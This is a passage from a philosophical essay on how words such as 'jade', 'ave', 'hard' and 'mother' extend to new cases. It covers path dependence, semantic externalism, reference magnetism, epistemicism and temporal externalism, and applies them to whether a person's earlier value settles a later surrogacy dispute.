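### Whether a principle explains the decisions

If one principle explained every outcome, speakers who seemed to be deciding how to use a word might only have been making explicit a rule they already followed. Levy describes two more of LaPorte's examples that help to test this. "Topaz" originally applied only to a yellow stone, and people extended it to blue stones with basically the same microstructure. They kept "ruby" for red stones, although stones of other colours have the same microstructure as rubies.

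| Word | Disputed case | Same inner nature as the clear cases? | Similar in appearance? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fish" | whales | no | yes | excluded |
| "jade" | jadeite | no | yes | included |
| "topaz" | blue stones | yes | no | included |
| "ruby" | stones of other colours | yes | no | excluded |

Whales resembled clear cases of fish only on the outside, and jadeite resembled clear cases of jade only on the outside, but people excluded whales and included jadeite. The two gemstone cases differed from the clear ones only in colour, and they also had opposite outcomes. So neither classifying by inner nature nor classifying by appearance fits all four cases. The Notre Dame reviewer considers the lack of a consistent policy behind such changes one of the book's most interesting themes. He is less convinced by LaPorte's idea that people constantly tend to remove vagueness from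 their concepts, and he sees no benefit in persuading everyone that birds are dinosaurs.

Each word may have had its own rule, so the lack of a common principle does not prove that people chose freely each time. Jewellers already called blue corundum "sapphire" before chemists found that it was the same mineral as ruby. "Ruby" may therefore have meant a red stone from the start, in which case there was nothing to decide. Similarly, chemists' use of atomic number may have settled in advance whether heavy water counted as water.

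Jade offers better historical evidence of a real decision. If LaPorte has the history right, the craftsmen could tell the two stones apart and still disagreed about whether to use the old word for both. An epistemicist could reply that the word already had a boundary the craftsmen couldn't locate, but this reply is as hard to defend here as it was for "mother". Massimi thinks LaPorte's argument works better for animals than for chemicals, because biologists have rival schools of classification and chemists do not.

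### What a person valued before the decision

Suppose a wealthy man in China, who has never seen jadeite, tells his sons that he wants real jade placed in his tomb. Soon after he dies, traders bring jadeite to his city, and within a generation everyone calls it jade. If LaPorte is right, nephrite determinately satisfies the man's wish and green glass determinately does not, but there is no fact about whether jadeite does. The word he used, and the concept behind it, had not yet been refined enough to settle whether jadeite counted.

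As with Edith and "mother", the sons can't justify using jadeite by citing a decision that other people later made about the word. A relative's objection that jadeite has the wrong composition is no better justified, because the father never made composition a condition.

Levy's comparison with koalas would change the verdict. If "jade" acquired a second, looser sense, then the father's word always referred to nephrite, and sons who filled the tomb with jadeite went against his wish, even though they called it by the same word he had used. Whether they did what he asked therefore depends partly on the history of the word "jade".

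The father may also have wanted something more specific than the word conveys, such as the stone his ancestors had carved, so his wish might exclude jadeite even if the word did not. But if he wanted nothing more specific, the sons have to add something of their own to his wish before it applies to jadeite. LaPorte counts refining a scientific term as part of progress because, as Levy explains, scientists can replace statements that were neither clearly true nor clearly false with clearly true ones. The sons can likewise replace an unclear wish with a clear one, but its clarity is no reason to think it was their father's.

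## Concepts that spread case by case

In LaPorte's history of jade, the carvers knew that jadeite was a new stone and argued about what to call it. The philosopher Mark Wilson thinks that words often spread to new things without argument, because speakers think each new use follows from the old ones. He presented this view in the paper "Predicate Meets Property" (1982) and developed it in a book, *Wandering Significance* (2006). If he is right, people can be confident about a new case even though their past usage would have fitted the opposite answer just as well.

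### The Druids' aeroplane

One of Wilson's examples concerns islanders who have had no outside contact. Jackman (1999) adapts it in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* and calls the islanders Druids. On their island all birds fly and nothing else does, and the Druids call these creatures "aves". One Druid, Edwin, believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things.

Suppose Edwin first sees an aeroplane in the sky. He calls it an ave because it flies. When it lands and he finds that it is not alive, he concludes that not all aves are living things. Now suppose he first sees the plane on the ground. He does not count it as an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that some things besides aves can fly. In both cases he thinks the word has kept its meaning, but he takes that meaning to be "flying thing" in the first case and "bird" in the second.

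In both cases, Edwin ends up knowing that planes fly and that they are not alive, but he learns these facts in a different order. Jackman explains the different verdicts by what is already entrenched when Edwin's beliefs come into conflict. If he has been calling the plane an ave, he keeps doing so and gives up the belief that all aves are alive.

A manuscript titled *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* retells the story with a plane that crashes before anyone sees it. Edwin takes the wreck for a house, although he had believed all houses are made of wood. He never learns that it could fly, so his verdict may differ simply because he knows less, an explanation that Jackman's version rules out.

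The same manuscript raises a doubt about the plane that lands. One would expect Edwin to stop calling it an ave, or to be unsure what to call it, once he sees it close up. People often withdraw descriptions this way. A hunter who finds that he has shot a wooden decoy stops calling it a duck rather than concluding that some ducks are made of wood. Jackman needs "ave" to differ from "duck", and he stipulates that Edwin's beliefs about aves favour "bird" and "flying thing" equally. The story therefore shows what could happen to a word whose usage is evenly balanced, but not that many words are like this. Wilson, however, thought that such cases arise almost whenever science enlarges people's view of the world.

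Jackman's second case, also adapted from Wilson, varies the order of expeditions instead of the order of Edwin's sightings. Naturalists name "Grant's zebra" after seeing animals in Kenya, and later name a different-looking kind "Chapman's zebra" in what is now Zimbabwe. They then discover that the two kinds interbreed near the Zambezi river and shade into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi before going further south, they would probably have applied "Grant's zebra" to the whole species, and they would have made no mistake about zebras whichever order they travelled in.

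Before the plane arrives, "ave" could be made precise as either "bird" or "flying thing". Jackman applies Field's theory of partial reference to the Druids' sentences at that stage. "Some aves are tasty" is true on both readings, while "All aves lay eggs" is true of birds and false of flying things, so it is neither true nor false. Jackman himself prefers to let Edwin's later use settle what Edwin meant all along. Wilson instead held that evidence for a word's extension should come only from what one can reasonably extrapolate from the community's practice at the time.

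### Patches and theory facades

Wilson uses the term "patch" for a local area of use in which a concept has its own rules of application. In *Wandering Significance*, a critical review of Wilson's book, Whiting reconstructs how new patches form. People keep using a word in a certain way because it helps them achieve something, such as choosing a material that will not wear out. When they meet slightly different things, they carry over the tests and inferences that worked before. Sometimes the word shifts to a different property without anyone noticing, which Wilson calls property-dragging. At other times the old procedures do not settle how to apply the word, and speakers proceed cautiously until their use of it fits the new surroundings.

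A theory facade is a set of patches joined together that looks like one uniform theory or concept. Wilson thinks that classical mechanics is a facade, and one of his examples is the physics of billiard balls. A physicist can begin by treating the balls as perfectly rigid. To describe what happens inside them when they collide, she has to drop that idealisation and use different equations, and at high pressures she also has to consider shock waves. In *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages*, Brandom (2007) reports Wilson's argument that this series of corrections may have no last stage and may lead back to where it began.

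Wilson calls facades "triumphs of efficient linguistic engineering", because they let people with limited powers of calculation describe an extremely complicated world. An engineer who treats a steel beam as rigid can ignore almost everything its atoms are doing and still get usable answers, as long as she stays within the patch where that simplification is safe.

### Hardness and weight

Brandom uses the word "hard" to explain patches. Hardness is roughly resistance to penetration, but people can test it by pressing, squeezing, striking, scratching, cutting or rubbing, and the results do not always agree. Glass will scratch copper, yet a hammer blow that only dents the copper will shatter the glass. People therefore use different tests for different materials, and each test detects a somewhat different property.

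| Patch | Usual tests | Property tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber and plastics | pressing, squeezing | resistance to a steady load |
| Ceramics | scratching, cutting | resistance to a sharp edge |
| Metals | striking, rubbing | resistance to blows and wear |

The patches overlap at their edges, because some materials are brittle enough for a scratch test and soft enough for a pressing test. Suppose a laboratory has two samples of plastic filled with ceramic powder. Sample A resists scratches better, while sample B gives less under a weight. A ceramics engineer extends her usual scratch test to the samples and reports that A is harder. A plastics specialist extends his usual pressing test and reports that B is harder. Neither has misused the word or made a faulty measurement. Brandom concludes that there may be no straightforward fact about which of two such samples is harder. He calls this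 path dependence, because the verdict depends on which patch one starts from.

Some patches meet without overlapping. The physicist Ludwig Prandtl described fluid flowing past a wing as a still layer at the surface and a freely moving region further out. Between them is a boundary layer where neither region's equations hold. A third patch can describe the flow there, but not at the patch's own two edges. Waismann similarly argued that lengthening a definition still leaves some possible cases undecided.

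"Weight" has a different structure, which Wilson compares to an atlas whose maps show the same Earth in different projections. A sailor navigating by compass needs the Mercator projection, while someone comparing the areas of countries needs a different one. Similarly, "weight" can mean mass, gravitational force, or the work needed to move something relative to its surroundings. An astronaut on a space station 400 km up has the same mass as on the ground, and gravity pulls on her about nine-tenths as strongly. She is weightless only in the third sense, because she can drift off the cabin floor with almost no effort.

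Field's pair of rocks, one on the Earth and one on the Moon, involved only the first two of these. Unlike the kinds of hardness, those two have no edges where one gradually gives way to the other. Brandom says nothing in "weight" corresponds to moving outwards from brittle materials to malleable ones.

### The square root of −1

Wilson and Brandom also use a mathematical model of path dependence. A square root of a number *z* is a number that gives *z* when multiplied by itself. Every complex number except 0 has two square roots, each the negative of the other. The roots of 1 are 1 and −1, and the roots of −1 are *i* and −*i*.

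Complex numbers can be pictured as points on a plane. Let *z* start at 1 and move in small steps around the circle of radius 1 centred on 0. At the start, choose 1 as the square root. After each step, choose whichever root of the new *z* is close to the root chosen before. The two roots always lie at opposite ends of a diameter, so if the steps are small enough only one of them is close, and it is the only choice that avoids a jump. When *z* has turned through an angle *θ*, the chosen root has turned through half that angle:

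*z* = cos *θ* + *i* sin *θ*

√*z* = cos(*θ*/2) + *i* sin(*θ*/2)

| Route to −1 | Root chosen at the start, *z* = 1 | Root halfway | Root at *z* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half-circle, through *z* = *i* | 1 | 0.71 + 0.71*i* | *i* |
| Lower half-circle, through *z* = −*i* | 1 | 0.71 − 0.71*i* | −*i* |

Both routes start from the same value and every step is forced, yet they end with opposite answers. If *z* goes once round the circle and returns to 1, the root changes from 1 to −1, and a second circuit brings it back to 1. This is why Brandom describes the square root as a parking garage with two levels, where driving once around the ramp takes you to the other level. For the natural logarithm, the garage has infinitely many levels.

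The two routes give different roots because 0 lies between them. If one route can be gradually shifted into another without crossing 0, both give the same root at the end. So nobody could find the source of the difference by checking the steps one at a time. Someone who had only followed the upper half-circle would have no reason to suspect that a different answer was possible.

The model shows that two people can agree about a first case, extend their agreement without making a mistake, and still contradict each other later. It does not show that any actual concept behaves this way. In the mathematics, the requirement to avoid jumps forces each step, but nothing as exact forces Edwin to call a plane an ave. He might have hesitated or made up a new word. Finding out whether a word's speakers really faced two natural routes requires examining that word's history.

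The model also allows for facts about the roots of −1. Whatever route one takes, *i* and −*i* are roots and 5 is not. One needs a route or a convention only to single out one of them as *the* square root. Similarly, it is a fact that the engineers' sample A resists scratches better and that sample B resists pressure better. The difficulty arises when someone asks which is harder and expects a single answer.

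### How Wilson's cases differ from Waismann's

Waismann's radiating metal leaves chemists without guidance because nobody has limited the concept of gold in that direction. Edwin has two habits to guide him, but they lead to different answers. Path dependence can occur even in mathematics, which Waismann exempted from open texture. The definition of a square root settles, for every number, whether it is a root of −1, yet different routes lead to different roots.

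Some of Wilson's examples involve both problems. In one that Whiting describes, rubies on a cold, dimly lit planet reflect green light because their crystals have changed. One could call them red, as people call roses red in the dark, or green, because that is how they look where they are found, and both answers have familiar precedents. One could also say they have no fixed colour.

Another example is closer to Waismann's. If someone cools liquid water until it becomes a glassy solid without crystals, is it ice? Wilson doubts that the everyday notion of ice requires either answer, though it could accommodate one. Milkov (2010), in *Mark Wilson, Wandering Significance*, quotes Wilson's remark that "much of a language's potential usage is likely to be currently formless".

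Wilson's cases are harder to notice than Austin's for someone trying to keep a value unchanged. When Austin's goldfinch explodes, onlookers do not know what to say, and their hesitation is a sign that the word may not cover the case. Edwin does not hesitate, though he would have been just as sure of the opposite answer. Brandom suggests that people later retell a word's history without the false starts, so that they seem to have followed a single commitment all along. Edwin's feeling that he always meant "flying thing" may come from such a retelling. This strengthens the earlier suspicion about *Johnson v. Calvert*, where each side was sure that existing language favoured it.

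### One concept or several

If "hard" tracks a different property in each patch, people may have one concept of hardness or several that share a word. Brandom denies that "weight" is just ambiguous like "bank", because some of the inferences people make with one notion of weight also hold for another. In *One Word, Many Concepts*, Pietroski (2023) makes a similar distinction on grammatical grounds. A builder can say that the window they cut in the wall was nicer than the one they installed. "One" refers back to "window", although the first window is a hole and the second is a pane. But nobody can say that one bank was wetter than another and mean a riverside and a financial institution. Pietroski concludes that "window" is a single word that gives access to a family of concepts.

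"Mother" passes the same test. "The mother who supplied the egg was older than the one who gave birth" is ordinary English. So the single word "mother" does not show that there is a single concept behind it. In Milkov's example, several words divide up a similar range. English speakers call bad fish putrid, bad butter rancid and bad eggs addled, though one word might have been enough.

Pietroski also argues that a speaker can talk about windows without meaning either holes or panes in particular. Such a speaker already has both concepts, and can usually say which she means if someone asks. Edith's use of "mother" in 1950 was different, because she had never separated the woman who supplies the egg from the woman who gives birth, and so could not have said which she meant.

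Whiting thinks defenders of fixed meanings have a simple reply to Wilson. When people apply an old word to something new, either the new use fits the word's established meaning or the word acquires a new meaning, perhaps a very similar one. On this view, a patchwork is a series of concepts, each with its own fixed content. Whiting complains that Wilson mentions this reply without arguing against it. He adds, as an epistemicist would, that a word's meaning may settle whether it applies even when speakers can't tell.

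The reply is coherent but hard to apply to Edwin. To decide whether he changed the meaning of "ave" when he called the plane one, we would have to know whether the word had previously meant "bird" or "flying thing", and his earlier usage doesn't seem to settle that. A defender of partial reference can say that the word's meaning changed either way, because it had two candidate referents before and has one afterwards. Edwin would then be wrong to think that the meaning stayed the same, even though he may not have replaced any belief he would have called a definition.

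With values, whether a person has one concept or several affects what she has committed herself to. Suppose a doctor asks about inherited disease, and Edith agrees that Ada, who supplied the egg, is the child's mother. If Edith has a single concept of a mother, she has also gone some way towards agreeing that the child should live with Ada. But her answer leaves open where the child should live if the doctor's question belongs to a separate concept.

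### How far the account reaches

Brandom greatly admires Wilson's book but asks whether its lessons apply outside engineering. Most of Wilson's examples come from classical physics, engineering and applied mathematics, and he treats even "red" and "hard" from the standpoint of those subjects. Brandom considers three possibilities. Patches may be peculiar to technical concepts. They may already exist in every concept that describes the world, and be visible in technical ones only because specialists have studied those so closely. Or ordinary concepts may develop patches only when people apply them to unusual cases and demand precise answers. Milkov would prefer Wilson to concentrate on engineering and applied mathematics instead of trying to rebuild analytic philosophy.

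The third possibility fits "mother" best, since fertility clinics and courts extended the word in this way. That gives some reason to expect patches in value concepts, but it extrapolates from one word, and Wilson's evidence is about materials and forces.

Brandom and Whiting both worry about how the account fits with realism, the view that the world is a certain way whatever anyone thinks of it. Whiting objects that if correct claims in different patches can contradict each other, then what the world is like seems to depend partly on people's interests. For hardness, naming the test in each claim can answer this objection, since "A is harder to scratch" and "B is harder to dent" do not conflict. Brandom raises a more general worry, which he leaves open. Wilson describes words as adapting to properties that exist independently of us, but people can only describe those properties with more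 words, which may have patches too.

### What judges do differently

Judges also extend words one case at a time, and Jackman remarks that language develops much as case law does. Brandom proposes law as a further test of Wilson's account, because lawyers have examined and extended concepts such as contract and property in public for generations. He expects the account to fit these concepts but does not work through a legal example.

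Courts can manage these extensions in ways that Edwin cannot. Judges publish their reasons, while Edwin has no comparable record of why he first called the plane an ave. A later court can therefore see which feature of the first case the decision relied on and decline to extend the rule, and a higher court can overrule it. After *Johnson v. Calvert*, for example, a court faced with two women who both meant to raise the child can hold that the majority's intention test applies only to surrogacy.

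Precedent can also make the order of cases matter more. Suppose California's first such dispute had involved a woman who donated an egg and then claimed the child from the woman who bore it. The court might well have ruled for the woman who bore the child because she had given birth. Anna Johnson would then have had a precedent in her favour. By following earlier decisions, courts keep the law consistent, but they also preserve the effects of whichever case happened to come first.

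Jackman compares the idea that later usage settles what a word meant earlier with the idea that courts can fill gaps in the law retroactively. A court that does so applies a rule the parties could not have consulted when they acted. It may have to, because it cannot leave a child without a legal mother. Case law is therefore a good model for extending a concept openly and recording each step, but it gives no reason to think the final rule was in the concept from the beginning.

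### Two routes for Edith's value

Edith's belief that children should stay with their mother could spread in the same way as "ave". Suppose she lives long enough to hear about several medical advances, and first meets these cases:

1. A doctor fertilises a woman's egg in a dish and returns the embryo to her. Edith counts her as the mother.
2. A woman gives birth at 24 weeks, and her baby spends months in an incubator. Edith counts her as the mother too, although much of the child's early growth took place outside her body.
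3. A woman without a womb asks her sister to carry her embryo for the whole pregnancy. It has not mattered so far where the child developed, so Edith counts the woman who supplied the egg.

She might instead have met different cases:

1. A woman bears a child from her own egg, and Edith counts her as the mother.
2. Doctors move the nucleus of a woman's egg into a donor's egg to avoid an inherited disease. The child gets a tiny share of its DNA from the donor. Edith counts the woman who gives birth.
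3. A woman bears a child from an egg that is entirely a donor's. Someone else's DNA has not mattered so far, so Edith counts the woman who gives birth.

Ada, who supplied the egg, and Beth, who gave birth, now both ask for the child. Edith will favour Ada if she has followed the first route and Beth if she has followed the second. Either way, she will believe she is applying the value she has always had. Her confidence is no evidence that she is right, because she would have felt it on the other route too. She could discover the other route only by considering the cases in a different order.

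The last step on each route is larger than the others, and Edith could refuse to take it. She could also notice that in every case she counted the woman who meant to raise the child, so her past judgements fit the Californian majority's rule as well.

Engineers can get past such disputes by asking what they wanted the property for, but Edith may not be able to. Someone choosing a kitchen worktop can stop asking which material is harder and ask which resists scratches, since that is why she wanted a hard one. If Edith wanted children to stay with their mothers so that they would have the person they were most attached to, she can look for that person and set aside the word "mother". But if she thought it good in itself for a child to be with its mother, she has no further purpose by which to judge the two routes.

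## Theories on which the answer was settled all along

Edith's two routes look equally open because her past judgements fit both. But what "mother" applies to may depend on more than her judgements, or even those of everyone around her. Philosophers have suggested that a word's extension also depends on the hidden nature of the things people learned it from, on which candidate is the most natural, on details of usage too fine for anyone to trace, or on how people go on to use the word. If one of these suggestions is right about "mother", Edith may have reached the correct woman on one route and made a mistake on the other.

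### Samples and experts

Semantic externalism is the view that reference depends partly on the speaker's surroundings or community, not only on what the speaker believes. Hilary Putnam argued for it in 1975 with an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a compound he calls XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the liquids apart, and people on both planets believed the same things about what they called "water". Putnam held that even then the word applied only to H₂O when used on Earth and only to XYZ when used on Twin Earth, because people on each planet had learned it from samples of the local liquid and meant by it whatever was the same liquid as those samples.

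Tyler Burge made a similar argument about a speaker's community. In his best-known example, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh, but doctors use "arthritis" only for a disease of the joints. Burge says the man has a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some wider complaint, because the man means by the word what his community means.

If externalists are right, people can hold a value long before anyone can work out what it requires. Suppose a widow in 1750 wants to leave her goddaughter gold, and a dishonest goldsmith sells her a ring of an alloy that passes every test of the day. If she leaves her goddaughter that ring, she has failed to do what she wanted, and a chemist two centuries later could prove it, even though the widow never thought about atoms.

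Edith also learned the word "mother" from samples, the women in her street, but each belonged to many kinds. Each had supplied the egg that became her child and had given birth to it, and each was also a woman and a mammal. Philosophers call the difficulty of determining which kind the word names the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Henry Fairfield Osborn avoided it with *Tyrannosaurus rex* by saying that he was naming a species. Edith could similarly say that by "mother" she means a biological relation that only one woman has to a child. This excludes being a mammal, but it fits supplying the egg and giving birth equally well.

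Externalism works best when one hidden nature explains what people have noticed about the samples. The structure of gold atoms explains the metal's colour, its weight and its resistance to acid. No single hidden nature explains everything people had noticed about mothers. Shared genes explain why a girl has her mother's eyes, and pregnancy explains why she knew her mother's voice soon after birth. Chairs and promises may have no hidden nature.

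Burge's account can still apply to such words, since a community can have a settled use for "contract" even though contracts are not a natural kind. But Edith can defer only to the experts of her time, and doctors and judges in 1950 had no settled use for a case like Ada and Beth's either.

Deferring to later experts raises a different difficulty. Jackman (2005), in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, distinguishes two reasons for adopting other people's usage. An American in England may start calling his pants "trousers" because everyone there does, and that is no evidence of what he meant before. But when people defer to experts who know more about the world, they accept that some of their own earlier beliefs were false. An embryologist knows far more about embryos than Edith does, but nobody in *Johnson v. Calvert* disputed the facts about the embryo,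 so his extra knowledge gives her no reason to defer to him about which woman is the mother.

### The most natural candidate

Reference magnetism offers a way to choose between the kinds that a sample belongs to. David Lewis discussed the idea in the early 1980s, starting from the thought that some properties mark real divisions in the world better than others do. Sud, in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, states it as a way of scoring interpretations of a language:

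- an interpretation has better *fit* the more closely the meanings it gives to sentences match how people are disposed to use them;
- an interpretation has better *eligibility* the more natural the meanings it gives to basic words;
- the correct interpretation is the one that best combines the two.

The standard example is the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every green thing examined so far is also grue, so past use of "green" fits both properties. The magnetist says that "green" means green because green is the more natural of the two. Sud gives a similar example from arithmetic, in which "quadding" two numbers gives their sum if they are of moderate size and 5 if they are enormous. Nobody has ever added numbers that large, but "plus" still means addition.

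Magnetists also hope to answer a more general worry raised by Putnam. The true sentence "Fido is a dog" remains true if we reinterpret "Fido" as a name for the number 2 and "dog" as a word for a collection of things that includes 2. By swapping objects consistently throughout the language, we can give every word a bizarre reference without changing the truth of any sentence. We then couldn't tell from the sentences people accept that "dog" applies to dogs. Magnetists reject the bizarre interpretation of "dog" because the collection containing 2 is much less natural than the class of dogs.

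Lewis himself may not have held this theory. Sud notes Wolfgang Schwarz's argument that Lewis offered it only to people who already accepted some of Putnam's assumptions.

A magnetist could say that "mother" meant the genetic mother in 1950 because that relation is the more natural one. All animals that reproduce from eggs and sperm have genetic mothers, but far fewer go through pregnancy. Even before Edith heard that an embryo could be moved, she would have wanted the child to stay with Ada, who supplied the egg. If she later favoured Beth, who gave birth, she would unknowingly go against her own value. But it would be strange if the way other animals reproduce helped determine where Edith wanted a child to live.

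The theory also doesn't specify how to weigh naturalness against fit. People kept "ruby" for red stones, even though stones of other colours have the same microstructure. A magnetist can say that fit mattered more than naturalness in that case, but needs a principle to predict which will matter more in the next one.

Even with such a principle, two candidates might tie. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, considers a proposal on which several precise properties, each with a slightly different cutoff, are equally natural candidates for what "permissible" means. For example, a father watching his two-year-old daughter in a park may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and there seems to be no exact number of seconds at which looking away becomes wrong. On this proposal, naturalness excludes absurd candidates but doesn't remove the vagueness. Genetic and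 gestational motherhood might tie in the same way. Biologists use both relations to explain things, and the fact that one is more widespread among animals doesn't obviously make the other less real.

Sud raises a different problem for magnetists who think that only the meanings of predicates, such as "dog" and "green", can be more or less natural. A language also has logical words such as "everything" and "something". Sud credits Williams with an example that shrinks the range of "everything" but leaves every predicate with its natural meaning. A theorem of logic lets us cut an uncountably large universe down to a countable part without changing the truth of any sentence in a language of the relevant kind. So "everything" might cover only that part, and these magnetists can't object that any predicate has an unnatural meaning.

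Sud then proves that, given a weak assumption about what the language can express, the meaning of its quantifier (the logical word for "something") is radically indeterminate even if the predicates are not. Given a slightly stronger assumption, the predicates are radically indeterminate too. Sud takes this as a reason to let naturalness apply to logical words rather than give up on determinate meaning. The possibility of a tie is the more serious difficulty for Edith, because a tie would leave her value unsettled even if all her other words had determinate meanings.

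### Boundaries that nobody can find

Epistemicists don't need the winning candidate to be special. *Vagueness* (Watson 2026) defines their view as the claim that bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false, has no exceptions for vague words. Timothy Williamson's explanation of why nobody can locate the boundaries depends on semantic plasticity, the tendency of a word's reference to shift with small changes in use. If patch 545 is the last blue one in a row of colour patches, the last blue one might have been patch 544 had strangers made a few different remarks.

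Domosławski (2022) defends and refines this part of the theory, including its application to moral words. If it applies to "mother", then which woman Edith's value favoured in 1950 depended on how thousands of people she never met happened to talk. If they had talked slightly differently, she might have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings but held a value that favoured the other woman.

Moral words cause special trouble for this account. Horgan and Timmons (1992) adapted Putnam's planet in *Troubles on moral twin earth*. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, their target was moral realists who explained the reference of "good" and "right" causally, much as Putnam had explained the reference of "water". In Williams's version, a property that has to do with good consequences regulates the use of "permissible" on Earth. On Moral Twin Earth, the word's use is regulated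 by conformity to Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on principles that everyone could follow. People on both planets use the word to guide what they do and to praise and blame each other.

Suppose a visitor from Earth hears someone on Moral Twin Earth call an act impermissible that people on Earth would call permissible. The visitor will think that the two of them disagree about what one may do. With water, by contrast, travellers who learned the chemistry would conclude that they and the locals had been talking about different liquids. "Permissible" therefore seems to refer to the same thing on both planets, despite an enormous difference in use.

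Williams turns this into an objection to epistemicism:

1. According to Williamson, a word is vague because small changes in use would shift its boundary.
2. "Permissible" keeps its reference when use changes.
3. "Permissible" is vague, as the father in the park illustrates.
4. So the vagueness of "permissible" is not what Williamson says vagueness is.

An epistemicist might reply that a word can resist large shifts and still be open to tiny ones. Williams compares this to a stone loose in a hollow, which can wobble by millimetres although nobody can push it out. But he thinks the thought experiment is just as convincing if the two communities differ only over borderline cases. If people on Moral Twin Earth allow the father 50 seconds and people on Earth do not, they still seem to disagree about the same question.

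Schoenfield also illustrates the stability of "permissible" with a story about a couple agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible. An anthropologist brings them detailed data on how their community uses the word. The couple are experts on reference, so they work through the data overnight and conclude that the abortion is permissible. They have gone about it the wrong way, because no survey of usage could answer the question that was troubling them. Schoenfield directs the story at theories that locate vagueness in language and let small changes in use shift reference. It is awkward for Williamson too, because he also makes the boundary of "permissible" depend on such changes. He can reply that no real survey would be detailed enough to locate the boundary, but more detail would not have answered the couple's question either.

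Williams also mentions the objection that epistemicism implies moral truths nobody could ever know. Some philosophers think a fact can be a reason for someone to act only if that person could come to recognise it as one by reasoning better. If they are right, an undiscoverable boundary in "permissible" couldn't give anyone a reason to stop at 41 seconds.

Philosophers disagree about what to conclude. Schoenfield argues that if moral facts are part of the basic structure of the world, then moral vagueness is in the world too. Sud, in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, takes the challenge to be finding a theory of reference that predicts both vagueness and stability while keeping the vagueness in language. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* argues that several recent objections to epistemicism about moral vagueness fail.

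The objection has less force against epistemicism about "mother". If people on another planet used "mother" only for the woman who gives birth, a visitor could easily conclude that their word didn't mean quite the same as ours. But Edith's sentence "Children should stay with their mother" combines "mother", whose meaning seems to shift with usage, with "should", whose meaning doesn't seem to. If an anthropologist could show from the usage of 1950 that "mother" applied to Ada, Edith's sentence would imply that the child should stay with Ada. Edith would then have learned where a child should live from a survey of how people talk, which is hardly better than what happened to Schoenfield's couple.

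### What later speakers decide

Temporal externalism is the view that later use helps to fix what earlier speakers meant. On this view, Edwin's first encounter with a plane settles what "ave" meant on his island all along. Jackman supports the view by extending ideas that many philosophers already accept. People today can refer to Thales because their use of his name belongs to a practice that goes back to him. Jackman sees no good reason why a practice that stretches into the past should stop at the present, since today's speakers will be part of the past for later speakers.

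On this theory, not every later change in use counts toward what a word meant earlier. Speakers used to apply "girl" to boys as well, and nobody thinks they were wrong. Jackman's test is whether the later use was *accessible* from the earlier one. A way of making usage consistent is accessible if it preserves enough of the speakers' firmly held beliefs and classifications, and if no rival preserves significantly more. "Bird" and "flying thing" were both accessible for "ave", but "fish" was not.

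Jackman also denies that the future causes anything in the past. He compares this to a phrase like "the losing bet", which can apply to a bet on the day someone places it because of a race run later. Grant's zebras in Kenya have striped feet, and zebras of the same species further south do not. So someone who said in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet spoke truly, given how naturalists went on to use the name. If naturalists had extended the name to the whole species, the same remark would have been false, even though the zebras would have been no different.

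Jackman calls a word's meaning *settled* at a given time if it would be the same however history continued from then. This is separate from whether the word has a determinate meaning in the history that actually unfolds, so a word's meaning can be settled, determinate, both or neither.

| Status of the word | Jackman's example |
|---|---|
| Settled and determinate | "Ave" after Edwin has met planes |
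| Settled and indeterminate | A name that someone unknowingly uses for both of two twins |
| Unsettled but determinate | "Ave" before Edwin meets planes |
| Unsettled and indeterminate | A word whose speakers die out, or split into groups with rival uses, before settling on one meaning |

"Mother" in 1950 could belong in either of the last two rows. If all English speakers eventually use the word for the woman who supplies the egg, then Edith's value was about that woman from the start. But English law made the woman who gives birth the mother, while a Californian court chose the woman who meant to raise the child. If ordinary speakers in the two places followed their courts, the practice would have split, and Jackman would say that Edith had meant nothing determinate.

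Jessica Brown objected in 2000 that the theory does not match how people treat evidence about language. Suppose linguists in 1820 have a well-supported theory predicting that naturalists will one day apply "Grant's zebra" to several different-looking kinds. According to Brown, the naturalists of 1820 would say that the name was going to change its meaning, and would not take the prediction as evidence against their claim that Grant's zebra has striped feet.

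Jackman agrees about that case but denies that it is relevant to his theory, because linguists normally predict changes that have nothing to do with discoveries. "Zipper" became a general word because the brand was so successful, not because anyone had learned anything new about zips. But if a zoologist predicted that people would stop calling sloths mammals because sloths had turned out to be cold-blooded and to lay eggs, a listener would reasonably conclude that sloths had never been mammals. On his theory, only changes of this second sort, which make people's beliefs more consistent with each other and with the facts, affect what earlier speakers meant. *Temporal Externalism* (2003) also rejects Brown's objection as it applies to biology and other sciences that classify things.

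The reply works for sloths, but temporal externalists need a different kind of case. A zoologist who learned that sloths lay eggs would have a reason to stop calling them mammals. When Edwin learns that planes fly and aren't alive, he has a reason to give up one of his two beliefs about aves, but no reason to give up either one in particular. Jackman accepts this, and says that either repair would be an improvement and that speakers may defer to whichever one their successors make. He aims only to show that people do defer in practice, so he leaves critics free to argue that they *shouldn't* when the choice could have gone either way. For someone trying to stay faithful to a value, whether to defer in such cases is the point in dispute.

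*Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) claims more narrowly that the theory can be true of some natural kind terms. As quoted in *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?*, the paper holds that this depends on whether speakers are disposed to revise their use of a word when they learn how their community will use it. The manuscript objects that speakers would need a present belief that leaves something for future facts to settle, and that nothing could settle it yet. But people easily leave things open in this way, for example when they promise to obey whoever wins the next election.

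### When the agent controls the later use

The theory has a special difficulty when the person who holds the value also decides how the word will be used from now on. Suppose Edith is the last speaker of a dying language, and its word for "mother" has the same gap as ours. On this theory, if she starts calling Ada the mother, then Ada is the one she always cared about, and the same goes for Beth. Whichever she chooses, she will have been faithful to her old value, so that value can't guide her choice.

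Trying to predict what she will decide doesn't help Edith. Jackman points out that people can predict other speakers' reasoned changes of usage, but that trying to predict their own usually brings the change about. If Edith predicted that good evidence would lead her to call Ada the mother, she would already have that evidence and could act on it. But if the evidence is evenly balanced, she has nothing to predict except her own choice.

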